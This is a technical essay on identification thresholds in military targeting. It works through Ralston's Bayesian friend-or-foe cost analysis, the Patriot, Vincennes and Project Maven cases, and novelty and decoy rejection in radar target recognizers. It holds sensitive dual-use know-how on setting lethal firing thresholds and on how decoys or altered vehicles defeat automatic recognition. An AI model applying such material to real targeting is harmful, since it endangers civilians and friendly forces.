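Ralston's example combines four sources of evidence with invented error rates. One is identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The others are a visual sighting, a recognizer for aircraft that do not cooperate, and a network that shares track data between units. A missing IFF reply is 2.25 times as probable from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. For a "hostile" indication, this likelihood ratio is 5 from the visual sighting, 6 from the recognizer and 4 from the network. Ralston assumes that the sources err independently, so the four ratios multiply to 270.

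He sets the prior at 90 percent friendly, so the prior odds are 9 to 1. The cost ratio for the "hostile" boundary is also 9, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 81. Only two of the 54 readings meet this threshold. One is the reading with a ratio of 270, and the other, which differs only in that the network has no identification, has a ratio of 202.5. The rule with the lowest expected cost is therefore to fire only when the aircraft does not reply, both the observer and the recognizer identify it as hostile, and the network does not identify it as a friend.

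The table applies Ralston's results to 1,000 aircraft, of which 900 are friends and 100 are hostile.

| Label | Likelihood ratio | Friends | Hostiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | above 81 | 0.5 | 12.8 |
| Unknown, assume enemy | 6.3 to 81 | 39.7 | 64.7 |
| Unknown, evaluated | 1.8 to 6.3 | 21.2 | 6.5 |
| Unknown, assume friend | 0.9 to 1.8 | 44.2 | 7.3 |
| Friend | below 0.9 | 794.3 | 8.7 |

The system labels 12.8 percent of hostiles and 0.06 percent of friends "hostile". Because friends outnumber hostiles nine to one, about 4 percent of the aircraft labelled "hostile" are friends. Most hostile aircraft are labelled "unknown, assume enemy", but 38 percent of the aircraft with that label are friends, so a crew that took it as permission to fire would shoot down many friendly aircraft. With these costs, the system also labels nearly 9 percent of hostiles "friend", which might be the most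 alarming result for a ship's captain.

### What moves the threshold

Ralston next raised the friendly share to 99 percent, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign. The prior odds that an aircraft is a friend rise to 99, and the likelihood ratio needed to declare it hostile rises to 891. No sensor reading has a ratio above 270, so the policy with the lowest expected cost is never to declare an aircraft hostile. Even the strongest reading leaves a 27 percent chance that the aircraft is a friend, while a cost ratio of 9 permits at most 10 percent. With these sensors and costs, the policy makes no hostile declarations once friends exceed about 97 percent of the traffic.

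In another variation, Ralston lowered the friendly share to 50 percent and raised the cost of calling a hostile aircraft "friend" to 1, equal to the cost of calling a friend "hostile". Many more readings then led to a "hostile" label. The lower friendly share seems to explain this increase, because the formula for the boundary between "hostile" and "unknown, assume enemy" includes no cost for the label "friend". The change in share alone lowers this threshold from 81 to 9. Although Ralston considered the cost change more significant, its effect is to make fewer readings qualify as "friend".

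If the share of friendly traffic is fixed, a commander who wants the system to fire more readily has to assign a higher cost to leaving a hostile aircraft unengaged. If that cost equals the cost of firing on a friend, the cost ratio is 1. With 90 percent friendly traffic, the threshold is again 9, and the system fires whenever "hostile" is more probable than "friend".

Ralston also added three weak sources of evidence: whether the aircraft keeps to its assigned corridor, where its flight began, and whether it has done anything hostile. When the system is set to label half the hostile aircraft correctly, the share of friendly aircraft labeled "hostile" falls from about 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The added evidence also makes the case with 99 percent friendly traffic workable, because the strongest reading now has a likelihood ratio of 9,900. Ralston published the shares of aircraft in the first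 row below, the result in the second, and the sensor tables. The rest follows from his formula.

| Case | Threshold for "hostile" | Hostiles labeled "hostile" | Friends labeled "hostile" | Friends among "hostile" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% friendly, four sensors | 81 | 12.8% | 0.06% | 4% |
| 99% friendly, four sensors | 891 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 99% friendly, seven sensors | 891 | 12% | 0.01% | 6% |
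| 50% friendly, four sensors | 9 | 56% | 1.6% | 3% |
| 90% friendly, four sensors, cost ratio 1 | 9 | 56% | 1.6% | 21% |

The fourth and fifth rows have the same threshold and sensor performance, but friends make up 3 percent of the "hostile" labels in one and 21 percent in the other.

All of these results assume that the sources are independent. Ralston points out that a network report may come from an earlier visual sighting. If a "hostile" report from the network is based only on that sighting, it adds no evidence, and the strongest reading falls from 270 to 67.5, below the threshold of 81. A crew that counted the sighting twice would therefore fire without enough evidence. Mindrup noted in 2005 that researchers had done little work on what happens when this assumption fails.

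In this example, with 90 percent friendly traffic, any cost ratio of fratricide to a missed bomber between 6 and 22.5 selects the same two readings. The common objection that nobody can state the ratio exactly therefore hardly matters here. The prior deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an error in it has the same effect as an error in the costs. At a cost ratio of 9, raising the friendly share from 90 to 97 percent removes the "hostile" label altogether.

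### Adding civilians and time

Ralston counted neutrals as friends, which gives a civilian aircraft the same cost as a friendly fighter. More seriously, it assumes that both produce the same sensor readings. Airliners do not answer military IFF queries, so a missing reply makes a friendly fighter less likely without making an airliner less likely.

Adding civilians as a third class adds a third term to the loss function, and the system should declare "hostile" only if the expected harm avoided exceeds the expected harm to friends and civilians combined. Suppose that 80 percent of aircraft are friendly, 10 percent civilian and 10 percent hostile, and that a given reading is 100 times as probable from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly military one, but only five times as probable as from a civilian one. A system that treats civilians as friends computes a 92 percent chance that the aircraft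 is hostile, which passes the 90 percent threshold for a cost ratio of 9. A system with a separate civilian class computes 78 percent and abstains.

The cost of misidentifying civilians also varies with the number of people at risk. A Tornado bomber has a crew of two, and an airliner can carry 290 people. If cost were proportional to deaths, mistaking the airliner for an enemy would have 145 times the cost of mistaking the Tornado for one.

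The loss accounts for delay through the cost of withholding the label "hostile" from a hostile aircraft. When the aircraft is far away, this cost is low because the unit can look again. As the aircraft nears the point where it can release a weapon, the cost rises and the threshold for labeling it "hostile" falls. If the cost ratio starts at 9 and reaches 1 at the last chance to fire, the threshold in Ralston's first example falls from 81 to 9, and the share of friends among "hostile" labels rises from 4 to 21 percent. A commander who approves only the 4 percent figure has therefore not approved how the system behaves in the last seconds.

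The cost of a missed threat also depends on where the incoming weapon will land. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces did not fire at six Iraqi ballistic missiles because of their predicted impact areas, a Central Command spokesperson said, according to Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The missiles were certainly hostile, but the crews judged that letting them land would do almost no harm.

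### Whether the harms can share one scale

The best argument for putting these errors on a common scale is that every confidence threshold already implies one. A unit that fires at 90 percent confidence and holds fire at 89 is acting as if firing wrongly were nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire. Writing that ratio down lets other people dispute it. Ralston made a similar complaint about the verbal rules of his day, which rested on intuitive judgments that were often sound but hard to study, justify or teach.

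Expected cost assumes that harms add up, but a fratricide can change how pilots and missile crews treat each other for the rest of a campaign. The command that sets the cost of a civilian death does not bear it, which gives the command a standing incentive to set it low. The law also limits some trade-offs. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, however valuable the target might be.

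These objections are relevant to how a commander should choose and review the costs, but they do not give a unit a way to operate without a threshold. They are also a reason to keep separate counts of fratricides, civilian deaths, missed threats and seconds lost, even if the software combines them, so that a fall in the total cannot hide a rise in one of them.

### Patriot in 2003

In 1999, Ralston named the Aegis and Patriot air defense systems as candidates for his kind of analysis. Four years later, Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to a UK Ministry of Defence summary reproduced in The Register (2004), the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the battery's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery fired, and both crew members died instantly.

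The prior heavily favored friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties, while Boese's figures cover 15 Iraqi ballistic missiles, nine destroyed and six left alone. If only one sortie in a hundred had crossed a battery's field of view, there would have been 27 friendly sorties for every missile. At Ralston's cost ratio of 9, the threshold would be about 246. A ballistic missile could well pass that threshold because it falls steeply and very fast. An anti-radiation missile flies much more like an aircraft, so a display symbol identifying one needed far stronger supporting evidence.

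Patriot engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of its 11 "hostile" labels were wrong, or 18 percent. Eleven cases are consistent with a true error rate of about 2 to 52 percent, but the observed rate is well above 10 percent, the highest chance of error that a cost ratio of 9 would allow for any single declaration. MIT Technology Review reported that a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, nevertheless called the system a "substantial success". Someone who gives enough weight to intercepting a missile can reach that verdict from the same numbers.

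The task force also found that the United States and its partners had deployed more batteries than they needed, 62 in all. The extra batteries lowered the prior probability that a detected object was a missile, because they encountered more friendly aircraft but no additional missiles. According to SpaceNews, the task force also concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy, the identification systems performed poorly, and the Army could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Ralston's seven-sensor example shows the possible consequences of that last failure.

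According to Fox News, a Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response. A false "hostile" label therefore also endangers the unit that issues it, a risk missing from Ralston's table. The Army already knew that identification was poor. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as "puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" for a robust fix.

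### Vincennes in 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, so the captain had a recent example of how dangerous waiting could be.

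Those two death tolls allow a rough calculation. Suppose an F-14 was certain to attack and would have killed as many sailors as died on the Stark. Holding fire then leads to 37 deaths if the aircraft is an F-14, and firing leads to 290 if it is an airliner. Firing reduces expected deaths only if the probability of an F-14 is above about 89 percent. If an F-14 had only a one in ten chance of doing that much harm, the threshold would rise to almost 99 percent. Prior odds matter too, since this was a scheduled flight on a commercial air route.

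Better-chosen costs alone would probably not have saved the airliner. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending toward them. Descent is much more likely if an aircraft is attacking, so the crew's likelihood ratio was badly wrong. In Ralston's scheme, costs and priors set the threshold, but an error about the evidence can push the likelihood ratio past any threshold that still allows the ship to defend itself.

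### Barisha in 2019 and the Somalia figures

In October 2019, US helicopters struck a van near the Syrian village of Barisha during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. The strikes killed two men, and a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right arm. Project Maven is the Pentagon's program for finding people and vehicles in drone video. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published jointly by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. The account of Maven's role comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

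The US military denies harming civilians. It maintained that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots, and in 2020 Central Command called the force used "appropriate, necessary and proportionately scaled". The survivor says that he and his friends were farm laborers driving home from an olive press. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties in Baghdadi* (2023) drew on the military's confidential report, which describes troops watching the van approach. The article does not mention AI. In 2024, Central Command told NPR that it was close to finishing a second review (*The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians in its 2019 Baghdadi*, 2024). Shabibi writes that the military never released the results.

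In these accounts, the software found a vehicle, and people decided that it was hostile. Their main evidence was that the van kept coming after the warning shots. According to the Pentagon report, those shots landed 15 to 20 meters ahead of it. NPR calculated that this would give a driver at 15 miles per hour two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. In that time, an innocent driver and a hostile one would both probably keep moving. The likelihood ratio of "did not stop" is then close to 1, so the observation should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

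Waiting did carry a risk. US troops were about 180 meters farther along the road, which the van would have covered in about 27 seconds at the same speed, and armed men could have opened fire sooner. The cost of waiting depends on how many of those seconds the commander could safely have used, which is not clear from the public record.

Shabibi's investigation also compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the counts. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, while the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, so most of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes.

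The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, and the military let lower-level commanders approve strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Intercept found no evidence that the software had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, told the reporters that its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

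The dispute over who counts as a civilian affects any attempt to set costs from experience. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions there at 91 to 167, while US forces have confirmed five. Error rates estimated from the official count would be 18 to 33 times lower than those estimated from Airwars' count, and the resulting threshold would be correspondingly too lenient.

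### The case for fixed limits

Before 2017, US strikes in Somalia required near certainty that noncombatants would not be hurt. The Intercept (2020) reported that the designation of parts of the country as an area of active hostilities removed this rule. It quoted Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had headed special operations in Africa, as saying that the burden of proof for targeting "changed dramatically". Near certainty is a fixed error limit that doesn't require assigning a value to a life. A pilot can remember it, and an investigator can check afterward whether a strike met it. Loosening it takes a visible decision, whereas someone could change a cost ratio from 20 to 5 in a settings file with little notice.

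Ralston required the system to label at most 1 percent of friends "hostile" and at most 1 percent of hostiles "friend", and to withhold a declaration otherwise. The system meets these limits, but with his four sensors and 90 percent friendly traffic, it withholds a label on about 38 percent of aircraft, including half of the hostile ones.

The limit's "hostile" labels are also more likely to fall on friends than those of the cost-based rule. The limit lets the system mislabel 1 percent of friends, and when 90 percent of traffic is friendly there are nine friends for each hostile, so about 15 percent of "hostile" labels fall on friends, compared with 4 percent under the cost-based rule. When 99 percent of traffic is friendly, the limit lets the system label the same readings "hostile", and about two-thirds of those labels fall on friends. The limit implies a weighting of wrong shots against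 withheld ones that changes with the traffic and can become one no commander would openly endorse. At 90 percent friendly, it treats a wrong shot as about twice as bad as a withheld one. At 99 percent, it treats a withheld shot as at least five times as bad as a wrong one.

Limiting the chance that each "hostile" label is wrong avoids this problem. A commander who requires 90 percent confidence for each label makes the same decisions as one who sets a cost ratio of 9, and the required likelihood ratio rises automatically as friendly traffic increases. If near certainty means 99 percent, the cost ratio is 99. Ralston's four sensors could then never justify firing, even if one aircraft in ten were hostile, and the unit would need better sensors or a separate rule for self-defense. The limit also depends on an accurate prior, so somebody has to update the estimated share of friendly aircraft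 as the campaign changes.

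## Rejecting unfamiliar target types and decoys

Ralston's thresholds and Chow's rule both use probabilities spread over a fixed list of classes. An enemy can field a vehicle that is not on the list, and farmers and aid convoys drive vehicles that nobody thought to add. A recognizer needs a separate test for these objects, because the posterior does not show that an object is outside the list.

### Why a stranger can score 0.97

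Suppose a recognizer trained on radar images of tanks, trucks and missile launchers receives an image of a combine harvester. The network produces a raw score z for each class, say 6 for tank, 2 for truck and 1.5 for launcher. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into posteriors that add up to 1:

p(class i) = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

Softmax gives a harvester with raw scores of 6, 2 and 1.5 a posterior of 0.97 for "tank". An ordinary tank whose scores are all eight points higher (14, 10 and 9.5) also gets 0.97, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

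| Object | Raw scores (tank, truck, launcher) | Highest posterior | log Σ exp(z) | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tank | 14, 10, 9.5 | 0.97 | 14.0 | Declare "tank" |
| Tank half hidden by trees | 12, 11.8, 6 | 0.55 | 12.6 | Ambiguity rejection |
| Harvester | 6, 2, 1.5 | 0.97 | 6.0 | Novelty rejection |
| Harvester half hidden by trees | 5, 4.8, 4 | 0.46 | 5.8 | Novelty rejection |

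The system should abstain on the half-hidden tank because it resembles two known classes, and on the harvester because it resembles none. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 withholds a decision on the two half-hidden vehicles but declares the harvester a tank. Raising the threshold to 0.95 doesn't change the harvester's label, and a threshold above 0.97 would also withhold a decision on every ordinary tank.

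Chow's proof still holds, but it assumes that the posteriors cover every possibility. The rule therefore gives an expected loss of 0.03 for declaring "tank", even though every label on the list is certain to be wrong. Adding a fourth class, "none of these", would fix this. If 5 percent of objects are unlisted, and this reading is 100 times as probable from an unlisted object as from a listed one, the odds are about 5.3 to 1 that the object is unlisted. The posterior for "tank" falls to about 0.16, and Chow's rule abstains. The factor of 100 is hard to estimate, however, because designers have images of tanks but no sample of everything else. Novelty detectors replace that factor with a quantity that designers can measure.

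### Measuring unfamiliarity

The oldest approach measures how far a reading lies from each known class. Turnbaugh describes a version that Mark Friend developed at the Air Force Institute of Technology in 2007. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distance,

M = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of measurements, μ is the class average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the measurements vary together within the class. With independent measurements, M is the sum of the squared deviations, each counted in standard deviations. An object that is three standard deviations too long and four too wide for a tank has M = 25. Friend set each class's limit at the largest distance among the training examples that the classifier had labeled correctly. If that limit is 16 for tanks, the system rejects the object as unfamiliar.

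The method needs enough examples of each class at each viewing angle to estimate the average and covariance of its measurements. One badly measured training example can widen the limit for a whole class. The method also fails when unlisted vehicles have the same measurements as listed ones, as Turnbaugh found in his radar data.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, used a nearest-neighbor distance that does not assume any particular shape for a class. They took the output of a network's last hidden layer for each reference image, scaled it to unit length and computed its distance to its nearest neighbor among the other reference images. They set a distance limit that 1 percent of the reference images exceeded, and a new image beyond that limit counts as an outlier. The detector should therefore reject about 1 percent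 of images like those in the reference set, but the limit does not control how many unfamiliar objects pass.

OpenMax adds an "unknown" class to the raw scores before applying softmax. For each known class, the designer averages the raw scores of the training examples, measures each example's distance from that average, and fits a Weibull distribution (a curve used for extreme values) to the largest distances. When a new object arrives, the system uses the winning class's curve to convert the object's distance from that class's average into a percentile, then moves that percentage of the winning score to "unknown". If the harvester's distance from the tank average is at the 95 percent point of the curve, 5.7 of its 6 points move to "unknown", which then gets a posterior of 0.96. An ordinary tank at the 2 percent point keeps a posterior of 0.96 for "tank". The curve depends on extreme examples,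 which are few by definition, so it is unreliable for rare classes.

The energy score, log Σ exp(z) in the table above, is also called the negative energy and requires no fitting beyond a threshold. A threshold of 10 would reject both harvesters and accept both tanks. However, ordinary training does not control the overall level of the raw scores, because that level does not affect the softmax output. A large unlisted vehicle with strong radar reflections might therefore produce high raw scores for every class and be accepted. Density methods fit a probability distribution to the features of known targets and reject readings that are improbable under it. They need many more examples as the number of features grows.

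Designers can also train the network on examples of things it should reject. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, did this with "confusers", vehicles that resemble the targets but are not on the target list. One part of their training penalty pushes the network toward equal posteriors for every class when the image shows a confuser. The other part depends on the length of the feature vector in the last hidden layer. For a target, this part is (50 − length)² if the vector is shorter than 50, and for a confuser it is the length squared. After training, the system rejects any object whose vector is too short.

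This method depends on which confusers are used in training. A network that has learned to give short vectors to bulldozers may still give a long one to a new type of troop carrier.

### Combining the novelty and ambiguity tests

A system that checks for both unfamiliar and ambiguous objects usually declares a label only if the object passes two thresholds. Turnbaugh's classifier first picks the most similar known vehicle, and a detector specific to that vehicle then accepts or rejects the match. The ambiguity test compares the two best scores and abstains if they differ by less than a set percentage of the range of that object's scores. In a test without unlisted vehicles, this margin raised accuracy from 77 percent when the classifier had to label every object to 91 percent when it labeled 58 percent of them.

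Each test also rejects some objects that the system would have labeled correctly. If the novelty test accepts 95 percent of known vehicles and the ambiguity test accepts 80 percent, a system that applies both labels about 76 percent, assuming the tests reject vehicles independently. OpenMax needs only one threshold, because novelty and ambiguity both lower the highest posterior among the known classes. The system should still report the "unknown" posterior separately so that the operator knows why it abstained.

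The two thresholds rest on different evidence. A test on known vehicles measures how often the novelty detector rejects them by mistake. A test on unfamiliar vehicles measures only how often the detector misses the ones the testers chose, and no test can measure how often it will miss unfamiliar vehicles in general.

### Confusers in the MSTAR images

MSTAR is a public set of radar images of military vehicles that the US Air Force and DARPA released in the 1990s. Flynn and his co-authors, two of whom work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, combined it with simulated images. They used ten vehicle types as targets and three as training confusers, and left the remaining types out of training. They tested only on real images and varied the number of real images in the training set from 0 to 250.

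The AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen target has a longer feature vector than a randomly chosen confuser. An uninformative score would give 0.5.

| Networks | Real training images | AUROC | Accuracy on targets alone | Accuracy with confusers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.82 | 43% | 41% |
| One | 250 | 0.91 | 86% | 71% |
| 25, outputs averaged | 0 | 0.80 | 35% | 32% |
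| 25, outputs averaged | 250 | 0.95 | 92% | 74% |
| 25, outputs combined by another network | 250 | 0.95 | 92% | 76% |

When confusers are counted, the accuracy of the two best systems drops by 16 to 18 points, even though their AUROC is 0.95. Most of the drop in the averaged system came from confusers that the networks labeled as one of two particular targets. A commander would want to know which two, because a label often given to confusers should have a stricter threshold than the others. Flynn and colleagues chose their threshold from the same ROC curve used to compute the AUROC, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

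When unfamiliar vehicles are rare, a system with an AUROC of 0.95 can still reject more known vehicles than unfamiliar ones. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, one possible threshold rejects about 88 percent of unfamiliar vehicles and 12 percent of known ones. Among 1,000 vehicles of which 50 are unfamiliar, the system would reject 44 unfamiliar vehicles and 114 known ones, so only 28 percent of its rejections would be correct. It would also label the other six unfamiliar vehicles as known targets.

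In MSTAR images, the ground around a vehicle can reveal its type. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the central part of every image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on those frames still identified the missing vehicle 73 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. A detector tested on MSTAR could therefore reject a confuser partly because of the ground around it, and that clue would be missing if an unfamiliar vehicle were parked where the training tanks once stood. Flynn and his colleagues did not report a control with the vehicle removed, so the size of this effect on their results is unknown.

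High scores on MSTAR can also come from tests that include no unfamiliar targets. In *SAR-RAG*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) reported 99.24 percent accuracy for a language model that looks up similar radar images before it answers. They divided the images at random and held out no vehicle type, so the library contained closely similar images for every test image.

### Out-of-library vehicles at the Air Force Institute of Technology

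Turnbaugh worked with range profiles, which record the strength of the radar echo at each distance along the line of sight. His library held ten vehicles, including a Scud launcher, a T-72 tank and an American M113 troop carrier. Five other "out-of-library" vehicles appeared only in the test. They were a BMP-1 and a BTR-70, which carry infantry, and three vehicles from Soviet-designed air defense systems.

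He trained his detectors without any out-of-library examples. For each library vehicle, he trained a small neural network to separate that vehicle from the other nine, which stood in for unknown targets. Each network had a separate version for each 15-degree slice of viewing angle. He tried two kinds of network, which were right 70 and 81 percent of the time when he tested them alone.

Those percentages are weaker than they look because a detector that rejected everything would have scored 83 percent. For each library vehicle, the test contained 360 profiles of that vehicle and 1,800 out-of-library profiles. Turnbaugh's counts appear to show that the better network rejected 95 percent of the out-of-library profiles but accepted only about 9 percent of the profiles from library vehicles.

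The complete system, with its classifier, novelty detector and ambiguity margin, gave more balanced results. The table shows results for one radar channel, with Friend's earlier system for comparison.

| System and conditions | Looks at each vehicle | Out-of-library vehicles caught | Declaration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, same conditions as training | 10 | 46% | 99% |
| Turnbaugh, same conditions as training | 1 | 66% | 55% |
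| Turnbaugh, same conditions as training | 10 | 95% | 69% |
| Turnbaugh, steeper viewing angle | 1 | 53% | 54% |
| Turnbaugh, steeper viewing angle | 10 | 83% | 68% |

Turnbaugh described the comparison with Friend as a trade-off, since his own system catches more unfamiliar targets partly by making fewer declarations. Steepening the viewing angle to 10 degrees below the horizon, from 6 to 8 degrees in training, cut the share of unfamiliar targets caught by a single look from 66 to 53 percent.

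With ten looks and the original viewing angle, the system made no errors on the vehicles it labeled. The test design probably contributed to this result. The library and test profiles came from the same collection, and Turnbaugh reshuffled them at random for his repeated trials. Shaya avoids random splits because images of one vehicle from neighboring angles are nearly identical, so a random split puts almost the same image in both sets.

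### Unfamiliar vehicles and unfamiliar conditions

A sensor reading can look unusual because the object is new or because a familiar object appears under new conditions. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) call a change in conditions covariate shift and the appearance of new classes semantic shift. They argue that a model should label known classes correctly when conditions change and reject new classes. A novelty detector that measures only distance from the training data can't distinguish the two kinds of shift.

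Rainey and colleagues, from the US Navy, the Air Force and a contractor, trained 50 networks on simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise and examined four of them in detail. The nearest-neighbor detector flagged 1 to 2 percent of new noisy images as unfamiliar, as it was set to do. It also flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise, but these are easy cases because no radar would produce such images.

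The results for real vehicles were less consistent. Depending on the network, the detector flagged 48 to 92 percent of the simulated images without added noise, yet the networks still labeled most of these correctly. It flagged only 16 to 32 percent of the real MSTAR images, but the networks were less accurate on them. On 114 real images taken from a much steeper angle, the network with the highest share of images flagged (96 percent) was also the most accurate of the four. Rainey and her colleagues conclude that a novelty score can't replace an estimate of accuracy. In a new theater, such a detector might reject many vehicles that the classifier would have labeled correctly.

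The opposite failure occurs when a library is complete for most vehicles but not all. Shaya trained a network on 40 types of civilian vehicle, withholding images of ten of them at a time from one viewing angle. The network saw those ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. When tested on them from the withheld angle, it labeled 89.5 percent of the images as one of the other 30 vehicles, compared with 75 percent for random guessing. Accuracy on the ten was 9 percent, compared with 22 percent when the network was trained without images of any vehicle from that angle. Shaya suggests that the network learned to associate the look of the angle with the 30 vehicles it had seen there.

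Accuracy on those 30 was 69 percent, so an operator would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Shaya calls the wrong labels confident but reports only the labels the network chose, not its scores. The network also had no option to abstain, so the experiment does not show how many of these errors a threshold or a novelty detector would have caught.

A recognition system can compare the viewing angle of a new image, which every radar already has, with the angles in its library for each candidate vehicle, and defer to an analyst when the gap is large. This check takes almost no computation and works before anyone looks at the image's content. It cannot detect that a vehicle is missing from the library.

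### Drone radio signals

Drone recognizers also encounter unfamiliar types, because anyone can build or modify a drone. In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) identify drones from the radio signals that carry their video and control commands. They cite an earlier network whose accuracy fell from 99.7 percent with two classes to 46.8 percent with ten, and note that earlier detectors of unknown drones lost accuracy on the known ones.

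Their system is a variant of OpenMax that trains on artificial examples of unknown signals. A second network generates these signals, and the designers keep those that the classifier gets wrong. They then retrain only the classifier's final layer on the real and artificial signals together, so the features that separate known drones stay the same. With 25 types of drone, they report accuracy of 95.12 percent when every drone is known and 96.08 percent when some are unknown.

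Both figures come from one public dataset of recordings, DroneRFa. Manufacturers also have no reason to disguise the signals of commercial drones. A hostile operator could copy the transmission pattern of a common hobby drone, and a system that uses only the signal would then report a known type.

### Decoys

A decoy is built to look like a particular target, so a better decoy looks more familiar to the classifier. A good one lies close to the known class, with a normal energy score and a high posterior. A stricter novelty threshold would reject real launchers about as often as good copies. None of the tests above included an object built to deceive. MSTAR does contain an artificial radar reflector called SLICY, but Ramirez and colleagues found that its images form a cluster well apart from those of real vehicles, so designers can learn little from it about careful imitations.

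Wartime evidence about decoys mostly concerns people rather than software. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had deployed wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher. According to a senior Ukrainian official, the decoys had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles after drones spotted them. The official had an interest in advertising the success, and the report described the decoys fooling drone operators, not an automatic recognizer. Still, it shows that a cheap copy can pass a visual check, and a camera-based recognizer relies on the same visual evidence.

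When decoys are present, the ratio of decoys to real targets matters more than the quality of the classifier. Suppose an area contains 10 real launchers and 30 decoys, and a recognizer labels 90 percent of the real ones and 80 percent of the decoys "launcher". It then applies the label to 9 launchers and 24 decoys, so 27 percent of its "launcher" labels are correct. The recognizer's scores cannot reflect this if its training data contained no decoys.

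Sensors can identify a decoy by features its builder did not copy. Wood and inflated fabric reflect radar differently from steel, unless the builder adds metal reflectors. A working vehicle has a warm engine after driving, leaves tracks that match its weight, and sometimes moves or transmits. Real launchers also need crews and reload trucks. If 60 percent of real launchers and 5 percent of decoys show engine heat when a second sensor looks, heat is 12 times as probable from a real launcher. Detecting it then raises the probability that the launcher label is right from 27 to 82 percent, and detecting no heat lowers it to 14 percent.

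These likelihood ratios do not last, because the enemy can put a heater in the next batch of decoys. Training on captured decoys, like training on known confusers, prepares the system only for the ones already found. An enemy can also exploit a novelty detector by altering real vehicles until they no longer resemble the library. Russian crews in Ukraine have welded large metal sheds over tanks to stop attack drones. A recognizer trained on bare tanks might well reject these as unfamiliar, and a unit that ignored novelty rejections would then ignore the tanks.

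### What to do after a novelty rejection

After an ambiguity rejection, the analyst has a short list of candidates. If the system can't decide between a T-72 and a T-62, it can abstain on the type and declare "tank", which may be enough for the commander. If it can't decide between a launcher and a truck, a view from another angle may distinguish them, because both are in the library.

When a system rejects an object as unfamiliar, it may have no correct label for it. More looks helped Turnbaugh's system establish that a vehicle was outside its library, but not identify it. A coarser label may also be wrong, because a harvester that scores as a tank may also score as a tracked military vehicle. The analyst has to work out what the object is without relying on the system's labels, and may need intelligence reports or a photograph to do so. Until then, the object has not been shown to be hostile,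 and a rule that treats unfamiliar vehicles as enemies would put civilians and allies with unusual equipment at risk.

An analyst can start by checking whether the conditions explain the rejection. If the viewing angle is far from anything in the library, as in Shaya's rule, the vehicle may be a known type, and a pass from a better angle could produce a normal declaration. If the conditions match the library, the analyst can search for similar images and compare them with the new one. Ramirez and colleagues' SAR-RAG system retrieves the five closest library images. In 54 percent of their tests, all five showed the correct vehicle type. For a vehicle type missing from the library, all five would be wrong, so the display should also show how closely each one matches the new image.

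Their design includes a proposed step in which a person verifies new images before they enter the library. Shaya's results suggest caution about adding a new vehicle after a single pass, because the library would then hold it from only one angle. From other angles, the system would be likely to misidentify it as a vehicle it has already seen from those angles.

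## Taking another sensor look before asking a person

If trees cover half of a vehicle in a radar image, an analyst may be no better able to identify it than the recognizer. A second image from the other side of the trees could make the vehicle identifiable without the analyst's help. The system can therefore respond to an abstention by collecting more data. The designer has to decide how many looks the system may take, when it should stop, and what happens to an object that is still unidentified.

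### Two thresholds and a running product

The standard procedure is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War. The system starts with a running product of 1 and, after each look, multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of the new reading. It declares "hostile" if the product reaches an upper threshold A, declares "friendly" if it falls to a lower threshold B, and otherwise looks again.

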